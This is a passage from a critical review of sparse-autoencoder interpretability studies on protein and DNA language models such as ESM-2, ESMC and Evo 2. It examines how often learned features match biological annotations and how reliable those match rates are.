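The raw counts make the difference look larger than it is, because each layer has 32 times as many features as neurons. The match rates are 14% for neurons (46 of 320) and 25% for features (2,548 of 10,240), so a feature is less than twice as likely as a neuron to match a known concept. Concept coverage differs much more, and is nearly ten times as high for features as for neurons. The neurons that match respond mostly to a few large, common domains, such as those of protein kinases and of ABC transporters, which pump molecules across membranes.

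Simon and Zou take the gap between features and neurons as strong evidence that ESM-2 stores concepts in superposition, and the coverage figures support this interpretation better than the counts do. If most concepts had their own neuron, the neurons would cover most of what the features cover. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since SAEs trained on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights matched no Swiss-Prot concepts.

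The comparison favours the features over the neurons in two ways. Simon and Zou chose the SAE for each layer by its agreement with Swiss-Prot, but made no such selection for the neurons. They also rescaled each neuron's values to run from 0 to 1 and counted the neuron as on when it was above a threshold, so a neuron that signals a concept with a strongly negative value could never match. These advantages probably explain some of the tenfold gap, but it would be surprising if they explained all of it.

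The 143 concepts also seem to be a total across all six layers of the model, because the published list of matched concepts combines the layers and has about that many entries. A single layer presumably covers fewer.

### 25% or less than 20%

Simon and Zou also write that Swiss-Prot concepts label less than 20% of features across layers. That would be fewer than 2,048 of the 10,240 features, which seems to contradict the figure of 2,548.

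The number 2,548 is probably a count of pairs. The caption of their results figure calls it a count of features, but their methods section describes counting every pair of a feature and a concept that scores above 0.5 on both halves of the data. One feature can easily produce two pairs. For example, many bacteria sense their surroundings with proteins that contain a "response regulatory" domain, which the cell switches on by attaching a phosphate to one particular aspartate. Swiss-Prot labels the domain and the modified aspartate separately. A feature that fires on exactly that residue has perfect precision and perfect domain-level recall for both concepts, so it counts twice. If 2,548 pairs came from fewer than 2,048 features, the average matched feature would have at least 1.24 concepts, which is quite believable.

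Alternatively, 25% may be the figure for the best layer and "less than 20%" the average over all six. The review *From conservation scores to language models* gives 2,309 features, with the same 143 concepts and 46 neurons. That is 22.5% of the dictionary, which is still too high if fewer than 20% of features match in every layer. On any of these readings, roughly a fifth of the features match a Swiss-Prot annotation.

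### Groups of similar features

There are over 2,500 matches but only 143 concepts, so many features must share a label. To see how these features differ, Simon and Zou grouped together those that the SAE uses to add vectors in nearly the same direction to the model's activations.

One group of features responds to protein kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate to other proteins. Simon and Zou looked closely at three of them. All three fire in the part of the kinase that binds its target molecules, but at different places. One fires on a helix and a strand just before the catalytic loop, the stretch that carries out the reaction, and the other two fire on separate spots near the loop. Each also fires at more than 0.8 of its maximum on the proteins that most strongly activate the other two, so the three features seem to respond to much the same kinases and to differ in which part they mark.

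The three barrel features described earlier also have similar directions, although some are more general than others. A general category and a special case of it can therefore lie close together in activation space. Three features for glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars, show both kinds of difference. They fire on nearby but distinct places in the same protein, and one of them hardly responds to the proteins that activate the other two most strongly. None of the three matches a Swiss-Prot concept, although they behave in about as orderly a way as the kinase features.

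Swiss-Prot would label all the kinase features "protein kinase domain", which is correct but much less informative than where each feature fires. The number of matched features is therefore a poor measure of how many different things ESM-2 has learned, because a larger dictionary could divide the kinase domain into still smaller pieces and add a match for each.

Simon and Zou also described features without using labels. For each protein on which a feature fired strongly, they found the residue where it was strongest. They then measured its average strength on the residues within two positions along the chain, and separately on those within 6 ångströms in the folded structure (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). They compared both averages with those from randomly shuffled strengths to see whether the firing clusters in the sequence, in space or in both. Some features fired on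 residues far apart in the chain but close together in the folded protein. ESM-2 never receives a structure, so it must have inferred this closeness from sequences. Residues that touch tend to have coupled mutations, which would be enough for that inference.

### Family-specific and generic features

Adams and colleagues found both generic and family-specific features in protein language models, and concluded that the models represent a protein with a combination of the two. A generic feature, such as one for glycine, can fire in almost any protein, while a family-specific feature, such as one for kinases, is useful only for that family. A residue in a kinase might, for example, activate one feature for its amino acid, one for its place in a helix and one for the stretch before a kinase's catalytic loop.

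The match rate depends partly on the mix of family-specific and generic features. Databases organise proteins largely by family, so a family-specific feature has a good chance of matching an entry. A generic feature may have no entry to match, even when its meaning is obvious. Simon and Zou found features that detect glycine with an F1 of up to 0.995, but glycine is a letter of the sequence, not a Swiss-Prot annotation. Even a perfect glycine detector would therefore count as unmatched unless it happened to overlap with an annotation for something else.

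Adams and colleagues also trained probes on the features. The weights of such a probe are easier to read than those of a probe on neurons. A linear one has the form

$$\hat{y} = w_0 + \sum_i w_i \bar{f}_i ,$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted property of a protein and $\bar{f}_i$ summarises the strength of feature $i$ over the whole protein, for instance as an average. The weight $w_i$ says how much feature $i$ raises or lowers the prediction. In a probe for proteins that end up in the cell nucleus, one would hope to see a large positive weight on a feature for the short, positively charged stretches that direct proteins there, and a negative weight on a feature for the signals that send proteins out of the cell.

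Adams and colleagues report that such probes identify known sequence determinants of where a protein goes in the cell and of thermostability, its ability to withstand heat. Some of the predictive features had no known link to the property they predicted, and the researchers suggest that these features may be involved in mechanisms biologists have not yet described.

But a large weight is fairly weak evidence for this. Heat-stable proteins come mostly from microbes that live in hot places, and these microbes are related to one another. A feature that only recognised their proteins would predict thermostability well, even if it had nothing to do with what makes a protein stable. The known determinants are a useful check that the probe finds some real causes, but they don't show that the unfamiliar features are causes too.

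*Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations* (Gujral, Bafna and colleagues, 2025) found that the features were most likely to carry information about protein family and certain functions, including several metabolic and biosynthetic processes, according to MIT News.

A feature labeled with a biological process may detect only one protein family. Making the amino acid histidine, for example, takes a series of unrelated enzymes. If a feature detects only one of them, every protein on which it fires still carries the label "histidine biosynthesis", so the feature seems to represent the whole process even though it ignores the other enzymes. To show that a model groups enzymes by process, one would have to find a feature that fires on several unrelated families from the same process.

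### Larger versions of ESM-2

Results from a protein model with 8 million parameters may not hold for larger ones, and the largest ESM-2 has nearly two thousand times as many parameters. Parsan and colleagues compared the 8-million-parameter ESM-2 with the 3-billion-parameter version, which supplies the input to the structure predictor ESMFold. They applied Simon and Zou's scoring method to almost 31 million residues and 476 Swiss-Prot concepts. All their SAEs had 20,480 features and used 100 of them at each residue.

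| Study | Model | Dictionary | Matches | Concepts matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Zou | ESM-2, 8 million | None (320 neurons per layer) | 46 | 15 of 433 (3%) |
| Simon and Zou | ESM-2, 8 million | ReLU, 10,240 per layer | 2,548 | 143 of 433 (33%) |
| Parsan and colleagues | ESM-2, 8 million | Matryoshka, 20,480 | 287 | 72 of 476 (15%) |
| Parsan and colleagues | ESM-2, 8 million | TopK, 20,480 | 844 | 95 of 476 (20%) |
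| Parsan and colleagues | ESM-2, 3 billion | Matryoshka, 20,480 | 2,677 | 233 of 476 (49%) |
| Parsan and colleagues | ESM-2, 3 billion | TopK, 20,480 | 2,461 | 233 of 476 (49%) |

Each match in the last four rows is a pair of one feature and one concept. The first two rows give the figures for the best layer, and their matches are probably also pairs.

The larger model's best features have a higher F1 than the small model's on over 400 of the 476 concepts, and the average improvement is 0.25. The gain is greatest for domains, where coverage rises from 19.5–28.1% to 76%. The choice between TopK and Matryoshka hardly matters at the larger size, since both reach 233 concepts.

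Model size is probably only part of the reason, though. The small model's activations have 320 numbers per residue and the large model's have 2,560. Both SAEs can use 100 features to reconstruct these numbers, so the limit constrains the small model's SAE much less. Since features tend to become interpretable when an SAE has to be sparse, the small model may have had a worse SAE as well as fewer parameters.

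Simon and Zou's results make this more plausible. On the same small model, they covered 33% of their concepts, while Parsan and colleagues covered 15% or 20%. The two results don't conflict, because the concept lists differ, and Simon and Zou selected their SAEs by how well they matched Swiss-Prot and apparently pooled six layers. But they show how much coverage can vary without any change to the protein model. Moving from 8 million to 3 billion parameters surely helps, but a fair estimate of how much would require comparing the best SAE for each model.

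### Pairs of residues and training with labels

All these SAEs work on one residue at a time, but some biological properties involve pairs of residues. A disulfide bond, for example, joins two cysteines that may be far apart in the chain. A single-residue feature can fire on both cysteines, but it can't encode that they are bonded to each other rather than to a third.

*PairSAE* (2026) applies SAEs to co-folding models, which predict the joint structure of a protein and the molecules it binds. These models keep a vector for each pair of positions as well as for each single position, and the SAEs decompose the pair vectors. A feature can therefore represent a relation, such as contact between two residues or between a residue and a drug.

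Features of residue pairs suit structure well, but they are harder to score. A protein of 300 residues has 90,000 ordered pairs. If each residue touches ten others, only 3,000 pairs, or about 3%, are contacts. In a protein of 1,000 residues, only 1% are. This low base rate makes high precision difficult, as it does for rare sites. Swiss-Prot mostly labels single residues and stretches, so contact labels would have to come from solved structures, which have the advantage of not being derived from conserved sequence.

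*ProtSAE* uses annotations during training to force chosen features to activate for chosen concepts, while the SAE still learns to reconstruct the activations. This should give cleaner features, because their meanings are set from the start. An ordinary SAE can produce a zinc-finger feature without labels, but in ProtSAE the labels help create the feature, as they do with a probe. A match therefore still shows that the activations contain information about zinc fingers, but not that zinc fingers are one of the units into which the activations would naturally divide.

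### ESMC and its 16,384 descriptions

Biohub's ESMC is among the newest protein language models with published SAEs, and it has an unusually large number of them. Biohub provides an SAE for every layer of all three model sizes. For one layer of each size, it provides SAEs with every combination of five dictionary sizes and six sparsity levels.

The SAE that Biohub has studied most closely comes from layer 60 of the 6-billion-parameter model. It has 16,384 features, of which TopK keeps 64 at each residue, so the average feature fires on one residue in 256. Biohub chose a layer three quarters of the way through the network because representations at that depth often worked best for a variety of later tasks, as they do in language models for text. Another depth might match a database of motifs or sites better.

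The SAE works on hidden states, the running total to which each layer adds its output. A feature at layer 60 may therefore represent something that a much earlier layer computed and later layers passed along. Biohub also trained SAEs on what each layer's MLP (a small network that processes each residue separately) adds to the total, and suggests using them to study what a particular layer computes.

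Biohub's *ESMC Interpretability and the ESM Atlas* reports finding 16,384 features that organise protein biology at every level from sequence to structure and catalysis.

Biohub set that number before training, though, and its SAE with 65,536 features for the same layer has four times as many. The number of features with a clear meaning is more informative.

All 16,384 features have written descriptions. Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* explains that a pipeline of AI agents wrote them by mapping each feature onto known biology from protein databases. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* counts the features by the category the agents assigned.

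| Category | Features | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Structural motifs | 3,096 | 18.9% |
| Ligand-binding sites | 2,984 | 18.2% |
| Domains | 2,254 | 13.8% |
| Membrane association | 1,938 | 11.8% |
| Disorder | 1,431 | 8.7% |
| Catalytic function | 1,189 | 7.3% |
| Interaction sites | 1,003 | 6.1% |
| Compositional bias | 967 | 5.9% |
| Chemical modifications | 698 | 4.3% |
| Repeats | 284 | 1.7% |
| Sequence motifs | 269 | 1.6% |

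These eleven categories add up to 16,113 features. If each feature has only one category, which seems likely from the total, the three remaining categories contain only 271 features, or 1.7% of the dictionary. So even if one of those were "unclear", the agents would have given a recognisable biological type to at least 98% of the features.

This percentage is far above any match rate for a protein model. In the SAE that Lu and colleagues trained on ESMC activations, only 21.3% of features received a label. The two percentages describe features from different SAEs, but most of the gap surely comes from how the features were labeled. A matching rule gives no label to a feature that scores 0.3 against every concept, but the agents still had to describe it.

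Almost a fifth of the descriptions are of ligand-binding sites, where a protein holds a smaller molecule. Yet in Lu and colleagues' SAE for ESMC, only 17 of 141 binding-site concepts had a feature of their own. These findings could both be true if thousands of features fire near binding sites but few match any particular one. Alternatively, the agents may have seen a list of enzymes, nearly all of which bind something, and named the binding site because it was the most prominent entry in the records.

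One could tell these apart by giving the descriptions to a fresh language model, having it predict which residues of new proteins activate each feature, and then repeating the test with the descriptions swapped between features. Simon and Zou did part of this for their 1,200 descriptions, but their test predicted activation strengths for whole proteins rather than individual residues. Biohub's model card and code repository give no score of either kind for the ESMC descriptions, so each description is best treated as a suggestion about where to look.

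Biohub also rescales feature strengths for users, which affects the features they notice. It divides each strength by the feature's maximum and multiplies the result by $\log(N/n)$, where $N$ is the number of proteins in a large collection and $n$ is the number in which the feature fires. The multiplier is 9.2 for a feature that fires in one protein out of 10,000, but 0.05 for one that fires in 95% of proteins, as a general helix feature might. The rare feature will be near the top of any ranked list and the helix feature near the bottom, regardless of their importance to ESMC. This is sensible for finding what is distinctive about a protein, and Biohub uses the features in its ESM Atlas, a map of 6.8 billion proteins. But someone who browses the top features of a few proteins will mostly see specific ones, and may conclude that the whole dictionary is that specific.

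### A comparison with mutation experiments

Laboratory measurements of mutations provide a test more independent of the models than most database labels. In deep mutational scanning, researchers make thousands of versions of a protein, each typically with one amino acid changed, and measure how well each version works.

*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* used such measurements to test features that match annotations, for example "kinase domain" or "ATP binding site". The SAEs learned only from activations on normal proteins. For each mutated version, the study looked for positions where a matched feature fell below its strength in the normal protein. One can write the number of these positions as

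$$n(v) = \#\{\, j : f_j^{\,v} < f_j^{\,\text{normal}} \,\},$$

where $f_j$ is the feature's strength at residue $j$ and $v$ is the mutated version. A single mutation can affect many positions, because the model computes each residue's activation from the whole sequence.

The study found that the more positions at which a mutation silenced a matched feature, the more function the protein tended to lose, although neither the model nor the SAE was trained on the measurements of function. For example, suppose an ATP-binding feature normally fires on twelve residues of a kinase, an enzyme that takes phosphate from ATP. A mutation in the binding pocket that weakens the feature at nine of those residues would tend to reduce function more than a mutation on the protein's surface that weakens it at one.

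This is good evidence that the features respond to something that matters for the protein's function, but weaker evidence that their labels are right. Protein language models already predict the effects of mutations well without an SAE, because a change at a conserved position makes the sequence look unlike its relatives. The same change would probably weaken many features, including ones that match no known motif, site or domain. If counting the positions where these unmatched features go silent predicted the loss of function equally well, the label "ATP binding site" would add nothing to the prediction. The label could still help explain the loss if ATP-binding features weakened mainly for mutations that damage ATP binding, and other features weakened for mutations that damage something else. An experiment that measured binding and stability separately could check this.

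### Which concepts have matching features

Domains are by far the most common matches, making up about two thirds of the concepts on Simon and Zou's list. Some of the other third are really names of single protein families. For example, "adenylyl removase" and "adenylyl transferase" are the two halves of one bacterial enzyme, which Swiss-Prot contains from many species. A feature that detects this enzyme and fires on any residue in one half will match that half's label, whether or not ESM-2 represents anything about its chemistry.

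The same pattern holds for chemical modifications. The list includes the phosphate-carrying aspartate of response regulators and a modified serine in carrier proteins, each at a fixed position in a well-conserved domain. It doesn't include phosphoserine, a serine with a phosphate attached, although Swiss-Prot records it far more often. Phosphoserines occur in thousands of unrelated proteins, often in flexible stretches that evolve quickly, and curators have recorded only some of them. The active sites on the list are similarly specific, such as the tyrosine that some enzymes use to hold on to DNA while cutting it.

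Features also match signal peptides, coiled coils, disulfide bonds, disordered regions and proline-rich stretches, which all occur in many unrelated proteins, so not every match depends on a family. Most of these have an easily seen signature in the sequence. A signal peptide, for example, is a mostly water-repelling stretch at the start of the chain. Features therefore seem to match best when a concept either belongs to a conserved family or has a recognisable local composition. A site has neither property if it depends on a few residues that folding brings together in a different arrangement in each family.

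Helices, strands, turns and binding sites are missing from the list, although Simon and Zou included all four types of annotation. The database is a likely reason for the first three, because Swiss-Prot takes those annotations from solved structures, which most of its proteins don't have. If one protein in ten had a solved structure, a perfect helix feature would have a precision of about 0.1 and an F1 of about 0.18. Earlier probes easily found helices and strands in the activations of protein models, so their absence from the list doesn't show that ESM-2 lacks the information. Binding sites are harder to judge, because the kinase features fire inside a binding site but their label could come from the kinase domain around it.

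The larger ESM-2 gained most on domains. Parsan and colleagues found matching features for 76% of domain concepts but only 49% of all the concepts they tested, so the other concepts must have fared worse. The scoring rule favors long annotations, as explained earlier, and there are also few known short motifs to match. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that by 2025 curators had collected only about 350 motifs in ELM, a database of short eukaryotic motifs. Confirming a motif takes experiments to locate the regions that share a function, and then an alignment to extract the pattern. A feature that detects a real motif will look like a failure if nobody has confirmed that motif.

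There is less evidence about how the choice of layer affects these matches. Simon and Zou's features matched more than the neurons did in all six layers of the small ESM-2, so that result doesn't depend on the choice of layer. The choice of a layer three quarters of the way through ESMC was based on downstream tasks, so it provides little evidence about whether sites and domains become clearest at the same depth.

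Using more databases is part of the remedy. In *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025) compare features with more than 20 sources of annotation, including codes that arrange concepts in a hierarchy. The standard codes for enzymes, for example, have a number for all enzymes that break bonds using water, a longer one for those that cut proteins, and longer ones still for particular reactions. A feature that is too broad for the narrowest code can match a higher level. They also align the three-dimensional structures around the places where a feature fires, a check that needs no labels. If the pieces have the same shape in different proteins, the feature is detecting something consistent, even if no database has a label for it.

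## DNA and RNA models: genes, splice sites and regulatory motifs

The most detailed public study of features in a DNA model is the work on Evo 2 by Brixi and colleagues, released as a preprint in February 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026. A genome has a wider range of labels than a protein. One base can belong to an exon, a codon, a helix in the resulting protein and the remains of an old virus, so researchers can compare the features of a single SAE with several kinds of annotation. Features match the parts of genes fairly well, but the evidence is much weaker for the short sites that switch genes on and off.

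### The Evo 2 SAE

The SAE works on the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2, not the 40-billion-parameter version. It takes the activation after layer 26 of 32, which has 4,096 numbers per base, and expands it to 32,768 features. BatchTopK keeps 64 of these per base on average, so the average feature fires on one base in 512.

The training data were the activations at one billion bases. Half came from prokaryotes (bacteria and archaea, whose cells have no nucleus) and half from 16 eukaryotes, including humans, mice, rice and yeast. Goodfire split the data evenly to find features specific to one group as well as features that work in both. For the eukaryotes, the researchers used only DNA within about 5,000 bases of an exon. Many of the sites that control human genes lie much further away, so this SAE had little chance to learn features for them. The researchers trained a second SAE on eukaryotic DNA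 alone.

Goodfire tried several layers and chose layer 26 because its features looked the most biologically interesting on a first inspection. Its researchers note that this is relatively late compared with their SAEs for language models, and suggest that a model with only four letters to choose from needs fewer final layers to turn the patterns it has computed into a prediction. Brixi and colleagues provide some independent support for the choice, since they compared exon probes on different layers and got the best results from layer 26. However, *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* found that features from Evo 2's intermediate layers were the easiest to interpret. Because Goodfire picked the layer by looking for recognisable biology, the layer's features probably match known concepts more often than those of a typical layer would.

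### Exons, introns and the boundaries between them

To find features for the parts of human genes, Brixi and colleagues used a stricter contrastive search than a plain difference of averages. They ran 50 exon-rich stretches of chromosome 1 through the model, each 8,192 bases long, and gave every feature the score

$$\sum_i f_i\,(4m_i - 3),$$

where $f_i$ is the feature's strength at base $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the base belongs to the concept and 0 if not. Each unit of strength inside the concept adds one point and each unit outside subtracts three. A feature therefore scores above zero only if more than three quarters of its total strength falls inside. The score is a total, so it still favours features that fire a lot. One with 100 units inside and 20 outside scores 40, which puts it ahead of a cleaner feature with 30 units inside and none outside.

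For each concept, the researchers then picked one of the features that ranked in the top 20 for the most stretches. The table lists these four features and three others that they found in different ways.

| Feature | Fires on | Labels | Reported measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| f/15680 | Coding sequence | Human gene annotation | F1 per base |
| f/28339 | Introns | Human gene annotation | F1 per base |
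| f/1050 | First bases of an exon after an intron | Human gene annotation | F1 per base, on the first 25 bases |
| f/25666 | Last base of an exon before an intron | Human gene annotation | F1 per base, on the last base |
| f/28741 | Alpha helices | Predicted protein structures, *E. coli* | Correlation |
| f/22326 | Beta sheets | Predicted protein structures, *E. coli* | Correlation |
| f/24278 | DNA just after a frameshift or premature stop | Mutations that the researchers made | F1 within 100 bases |

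For the first four, Brixi and colleagues sampled 1,000 human genes with at least five exons and counted a feature as active wherever its strength was above zero. This test is demanding because a feature gets no credit for activating just once in an exon, and the threshold is fixed rather than chosen to improve the score. The preprint plots the resulting F1 scores in a supplementary figure but doesn't give their values in the text.

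The researchers also adjusted one concept to suit its feature. They defined the "start" of an exon as its first 25 bases, a length they say they chose based on where f/1050 fires. No database has a category for this stretch. The feature still marks something real, but its F1 is higher than it would be against a definition fixed in advance.

Scores for the boundary features are also hard to compare with those for coding sequence, because boundaries are so rare. Suppose a gene of 30,000 bases has ten exons, nine of which are followed by an intron. A feature that fires on the final base of eight of those nine exons, and on one in every thousand other bases, has about 30 false positives. Its recall is 0.89, but its precision is 8/38, or 0.21, and its F1 is only 0.34. That would be poor for a coding feature but is fairly impressive for one that has to pick out nine bases in 30,000.

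The exon-end feature is the more surprising of the two, since Evo 2 predicts each base from the ones before it. Nearly every intron begins with GT and ends with AG. The model has already processed the AG when f/1050 fires at the start of an exon, but it has not yet processed the GT when f/25666 fires on an exon's last base. The exon-end feature must therefore reflect a prediction that an intron is about to begin, which the model needs to predict the next base. It could make this prediction from the exon's final bases, which are often AG, and from similar genes in the training data with introns in the same place.

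### Features in a bacterial genome

In the bacterium *E. coli*, Brixi and colleagues found features for genes, the gaps between genes, transfer RNA (tRNA) and ribosomal RNA (rRNA). tRNA brings amino acids to the ribosome, which builds proteins, and rRNA forms much of the ribosome itself. A gene can lie on either of DNA's two strands, which run in opposite directions, and some features fire only on genes that run one way. The preprint reports each feature's average strength on each type of annotation. These averages show which type activates the feature most strongly, but not the feature's error rate.

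Even a high F1 score is weak evidence that a feature detects protein-coding genes in bacteria, because these genes cover most of the genome, roughly 88% in *E. coli*. A feature that fired on every base would have a precision of 0.88, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.94. The same feature would score close to zero on tRNA genes, which cover well under 1% of the genome. On the page for its *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer*, which displays features on about 100 bacterial genomes, Arc Institute writes that many features have very high F1 scores, but it doesn't give the scores or the base rates there.

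The human coding feature, f/15680, also fires on bacterial genes, which Brixi and colleagues interpret as a sign that Evo 2 has learned a universal representation of coding sequence. The shared property may simply be a repeating three-base pattern, which coding DNA everywhere has because base frequencies differ between the three codon positions. Older gene-finding software relied heavily on this pattern, and a feature that detected it would work in both humans and bacteria. It would still be reasonable to label that feature "coding sequence", but it might also fire on artificial DNA that has the pattern and encodes nothing sensible.

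The two features for protein structure seem to represent something less directly tied to the DNA sequence. The researchers labelled each codon as helix, sheet or neither, using structures that AlphaFold predicted for *E. coli* proteins. They then correlated each feature's activation with these labels along each gene and chose the features with the highest average correlation. The researchers averaged the activations over each codon and smoothed them along the chain before using them to colour the preprint's pictures of folded proteins, which may be partly why the pictures look so convincing.

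The features might also track amino acids rather than protein shape. Valine, isoleucine and phenylalanine are common in beta sheets, and all their codons have T as the middle letter. A feature that responded to runs of such codons would correlate with sheets even if the model represented nothing about folding. Comparing the feature with a simple predictor that uses only nearby amino acids could rule this out. The preprint doesn't report such a comparison, so these two matches are less secure than those for exons and introns.

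### A feature that fires on broken genes

Brixi and colleagues found f/24278 by deliberately damaging genes. The cell reads a gene in groups of three bases, called codons, so losing one base causes a frameshift, which shifts every codon after it. For example, ATG GCT GAA CTG ACC encodes five amino acids. Without its fourth letter, it becomes ATG CTG AAC TGA CC. The second and third amino acids are different, and TGA is a stop codon, so the protein ends after three amino acids.

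The researchers introduced four kinds of mutation into human genes: frameshifts, premature stop codons, changes to a single amino acid, and changes that leave the amino acid the same. At 100 sites, they measured how much each mutation raised the average strength of each feature in the eukaryotic SAE, and listed the 20 features that rose most for each kind. Only three features appeared on the lists for both frameshifts and premature stops but on neither list for the two milder kinds. They chose one of the three and scored it on a separate set of 500 sequences.

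This experiment is better than a comparison with a database because the researchers introduced every mutation themselves, so no labels were missing and they could compare each damaged gene with the same gene intact. But the scoring was generous, since any activation within 100 bases after the mutation counted as correct.

It's less clear what the feature detects. Three of the 64 codons are stop codons, so if the shifted codons are roughly random, about 80% of frameshifts create a stop within 100 bases ($1 - (61/64)^{33} \approx 0.8$). A feature that fired only on unexpected stop codons could therefore do well on both kinds of mutation. Brixi and colleagues describe f/24278 as firing immediately after a frameshift, usually before any new stop codon would appear, which suggests that the model tracks the reading frame. Testing the feature on frameshifts that create no stop codon for a few hundred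 bases would settle the question.

### The woolly mammoth test

Brixi and colleagues tested whether the exon and intron features generalise by applying them to the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in Evo 2's training data. They ran the model on the region around one gene, PDK3, and the four features marked its exons, introns and boundaries.

However, Evo 2's training data included the African elephant genome. Mammoths and African elephants separated about six million years ago, and their DNA differs at roughly 1% of bases or fewer. The researchers also took the mammoth's exon positions from the elephant, because the mammoth has no independent annotation. The test was therefore very close to running the model on a gene from its training data and checking the answer against that gene's labels. It provides almost no evidence about whether Evo 2 can handle an unfamiliar genome.

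The elephant result is somewhat better evidence about the SAE, which was not trained on elephant DNA. The only mammals in its data were humans, macaques, marmosets and mice, whose common ancestor with elephants lived roughly 100 million years ago. The features learned from those species carried over to elephants, at least for one gene. But mammals tend to have the same exons in the same places, especially in genes for basic metabolic enzymes such as PDK3. A stronger test would use hundreds of genes from an isolated lineage, with all its relatives left out of Evo 2's training and the exons mapped from that species' own RNA.

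### How many features match anything

The preprint doesn't report what share of the 32,768 features match a known concept. It names or displays perhaps twenty, less than 0.1% of the dictionary. The contrastive search never examined the rest, so this figure isn't a match rate. Brixi and colleagues write that other features probably represent more complex biological patterns, but they base this on SAE results from language models, not on a survey of Evo 2's features. Goodfire mentions a large-scale comparison of features with biological concepts, using domain-level F1, but gives no results.

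The SAE is public, under the name *Evo 2 Layer 26 Mixed*, so anyone could estimate the share to within about six percentage points by checking a random sample of 300 features.

*Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* comes closer to a match rate, but its main result, an F1 above 0.7 in 26 of 55 tests, measures concept coverage. SAE features did better than the raw activations in 42 of the 55. Training the SAE on a mixture of species and on longer stretches of DNA made it better at recovering human annotations, so a concept without an SAE feature may still be present in Evo 2.

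Kalra, Paulin and Sedlazeck (2026), in *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering*, examined most of an SAE's features, but with a much looser criterion. Structural variants are insertions or deletions of at least 50 bases, and the software that detects them makes many false calls. They trained a smaller SAE with 4,096 features on the same layer of Evo 2, using the DNA around each reported variant. Of the 3,700 features that fired more than five times on the test set, 812 were clearly associated with real variants and 377 with false calls, 32% in total.

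Some of these preferences must be accidental. About 88% of the calls were real, so a feature that fired on ten random calls would have a 28% chance ($0.88^{10}$) of hitting only real ones and appearing strongly biased. The individual examples are more persuasive. One feature fired on deletions of Alu elements, which are repeats about 300 bases long with over a million copies in the human genome. Of the deletions that activated it, 98.7% overlapped a labelled Alu. That figure is less striking because Alus are involved in a large share of human deletions of that length, but the feature does correspond to a recognisable sequence element. Another feature fired almost only on variants from the X chromosome.

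### Transcription factor motifs

Regulatory DNA controls when and where cells use a gene. Much of it consists of short sites that transcription factors bind, and Brixi and colleagues looked for features that respond to these sites. They took 1,000 human promoters, each the 1,000 bases before the point where copying of a gene starts. For each feature, they collected the 31 bases around every position where it fired and stacked these windows. If the feature responds to a motif, the same letters should recur in the same column.

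Information content measures how consistent a column is. If letter $b$ appears with frequency $p_b$, the column has

$$IC = 2 + \sum_b p_b \log_2 p_b$$

bits. A column that always has the same letter has 2 bits, one split evenly between A and G has 1, and one with all four letters equally often has none. The researchers ranked features by how sharp and well-defined the peaks of information were, chose some of them by eye, and compared the resulting patterns with HOCOMOCO, a database of human and mouse motifs. The patterns they present closely resemble known binding motifs.

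This is weaker than a match as defined earlier. It shows that the sequences on which a feature fires look, on average, like a known motif, but not how many of a factor's binding sites the feature detects or how often it fires elsewhere. HOCOMOCO also contains more than a thousand motifs, so a short pattern can easily resemble one of them by chance.

Guan and colleagues trained an SAE with 8,192 features on the third layer of a small HyenaDNA model and scored the features against individual binding sites from JASPAR on human chromosome 14. Some features matched the motifs of two zinc-finger proteins and of a MADS-box factor involved in muscle development. Precision was relatively high but recall varied a lot, so the features were usually right when they fired but missed many sites. The SAE also had equally precise features for single letters, such as C, but these only detect letters in the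 input.

The JASPAR labels for a whole chromosome are predictions from software that marks every place where the DNA closely resembles a known motif. A match therefore means that HyenaDNA has a feature for roughly the same sequence, not that the feature finds places where a protein actually binds. Some zinc-finger proteins bind sequences inside repeats such as Alu, so a feature that marks one part of a common repeat could match a binding site without having anything to do with gene regulation.

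### Why regulatory sites are hard to match

Most binding motifs are short and degenerate, meaning several positions tolerate more than one letter. A motif with 10 bits of information in total occurs by chance about once in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ positions. The two strands of the human genome have about 6 billion positions, so the motif would occur nearly 6 million times. But a typical transcription factor might bind only 20,000 sites in a given kind of cell. At the other sites, the DNA is too tightly packed to bind or the factor's partners are absent.

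Suppose a feature detects this motif perfectly. If the labels are all the places where the motif occurs, its F1 is 1. If the labels are the 20,000 sites found in a laboratory experiment, its precision is about 0.3% and its F1 is below 0.01, even if it detects every one. The feature's score therefore depends on whether the labels describe the sequence or what happens in the cell.

Some labels, such as where a transcription factor binds, differ between cell types, and no feature of a DNA model could match them well in every cell type. A liver cell and a neuron have the same DNA, so the model computes the same features for both. If a factor binds 20,000 sites in the liver and a different 20,000 in neurons, a feature that fires on exactly those 40,000 sites has a precision of 0.5 for either cell type. Exon labels have less of this problem, because most exons are kept in the transcript in every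 cell type that expresses the gene.

The models may also represent motifs poorly, and an SAE can't find a clear feature for something that barely affects the model. Brixi and colleagues tested Evo 2 on DART-Eval, a benchmark of regulatory DNA, using the probability that the model assigns to a sequence. The 7-billion-parameter base model scored 0.97 at distinguishing whole regulatory elements from shuffled DNA. For individual transcription factor motifs, it scored only 0.63, where guessing would give about 0.5, although Evo 2 still did better than the other DNA models in the comparison. The low motif score probably has to do with training. Binding sites come and go quickly in evolution, and a ten-base motif that may or may not appear somewhere in a promoter does little to help predict the next base.

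### Conflicting results on Nucleotide Transformer

Two studies of Nucleotide Transformer seem to disagree about how well its features match annotations. *Hidden State Genomics* trained SAEs on all 24 layers of a 500-million-parameter version and correlated the features with reference tracks of regulatory activity. The resulting labels were inconsistent across layers. The study concludes that such models represent fine details of sequence and conservation, and that these correspond better to local molecular interactions than to regulation spread over many sites. The researchers then intervened on the features, because they judged correlation insufficient to show what the features do.

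*Decode-gLM* reports a more positive result, with more than 100 kinds of functional annotation found in SAE features from the same family of models. But it counted annotations across several layers and model sizes, and a good feature in one layer was enough for an annotation to count, so coverage grows as SAEs are added. It also covered diverse kinds of annotation, while *Hidden State Genomics* looked at regulatory tracks, which are probably the hardest. The two results are compatible if Nucleotide Transformer has features for many concepts but not consistently across layers.

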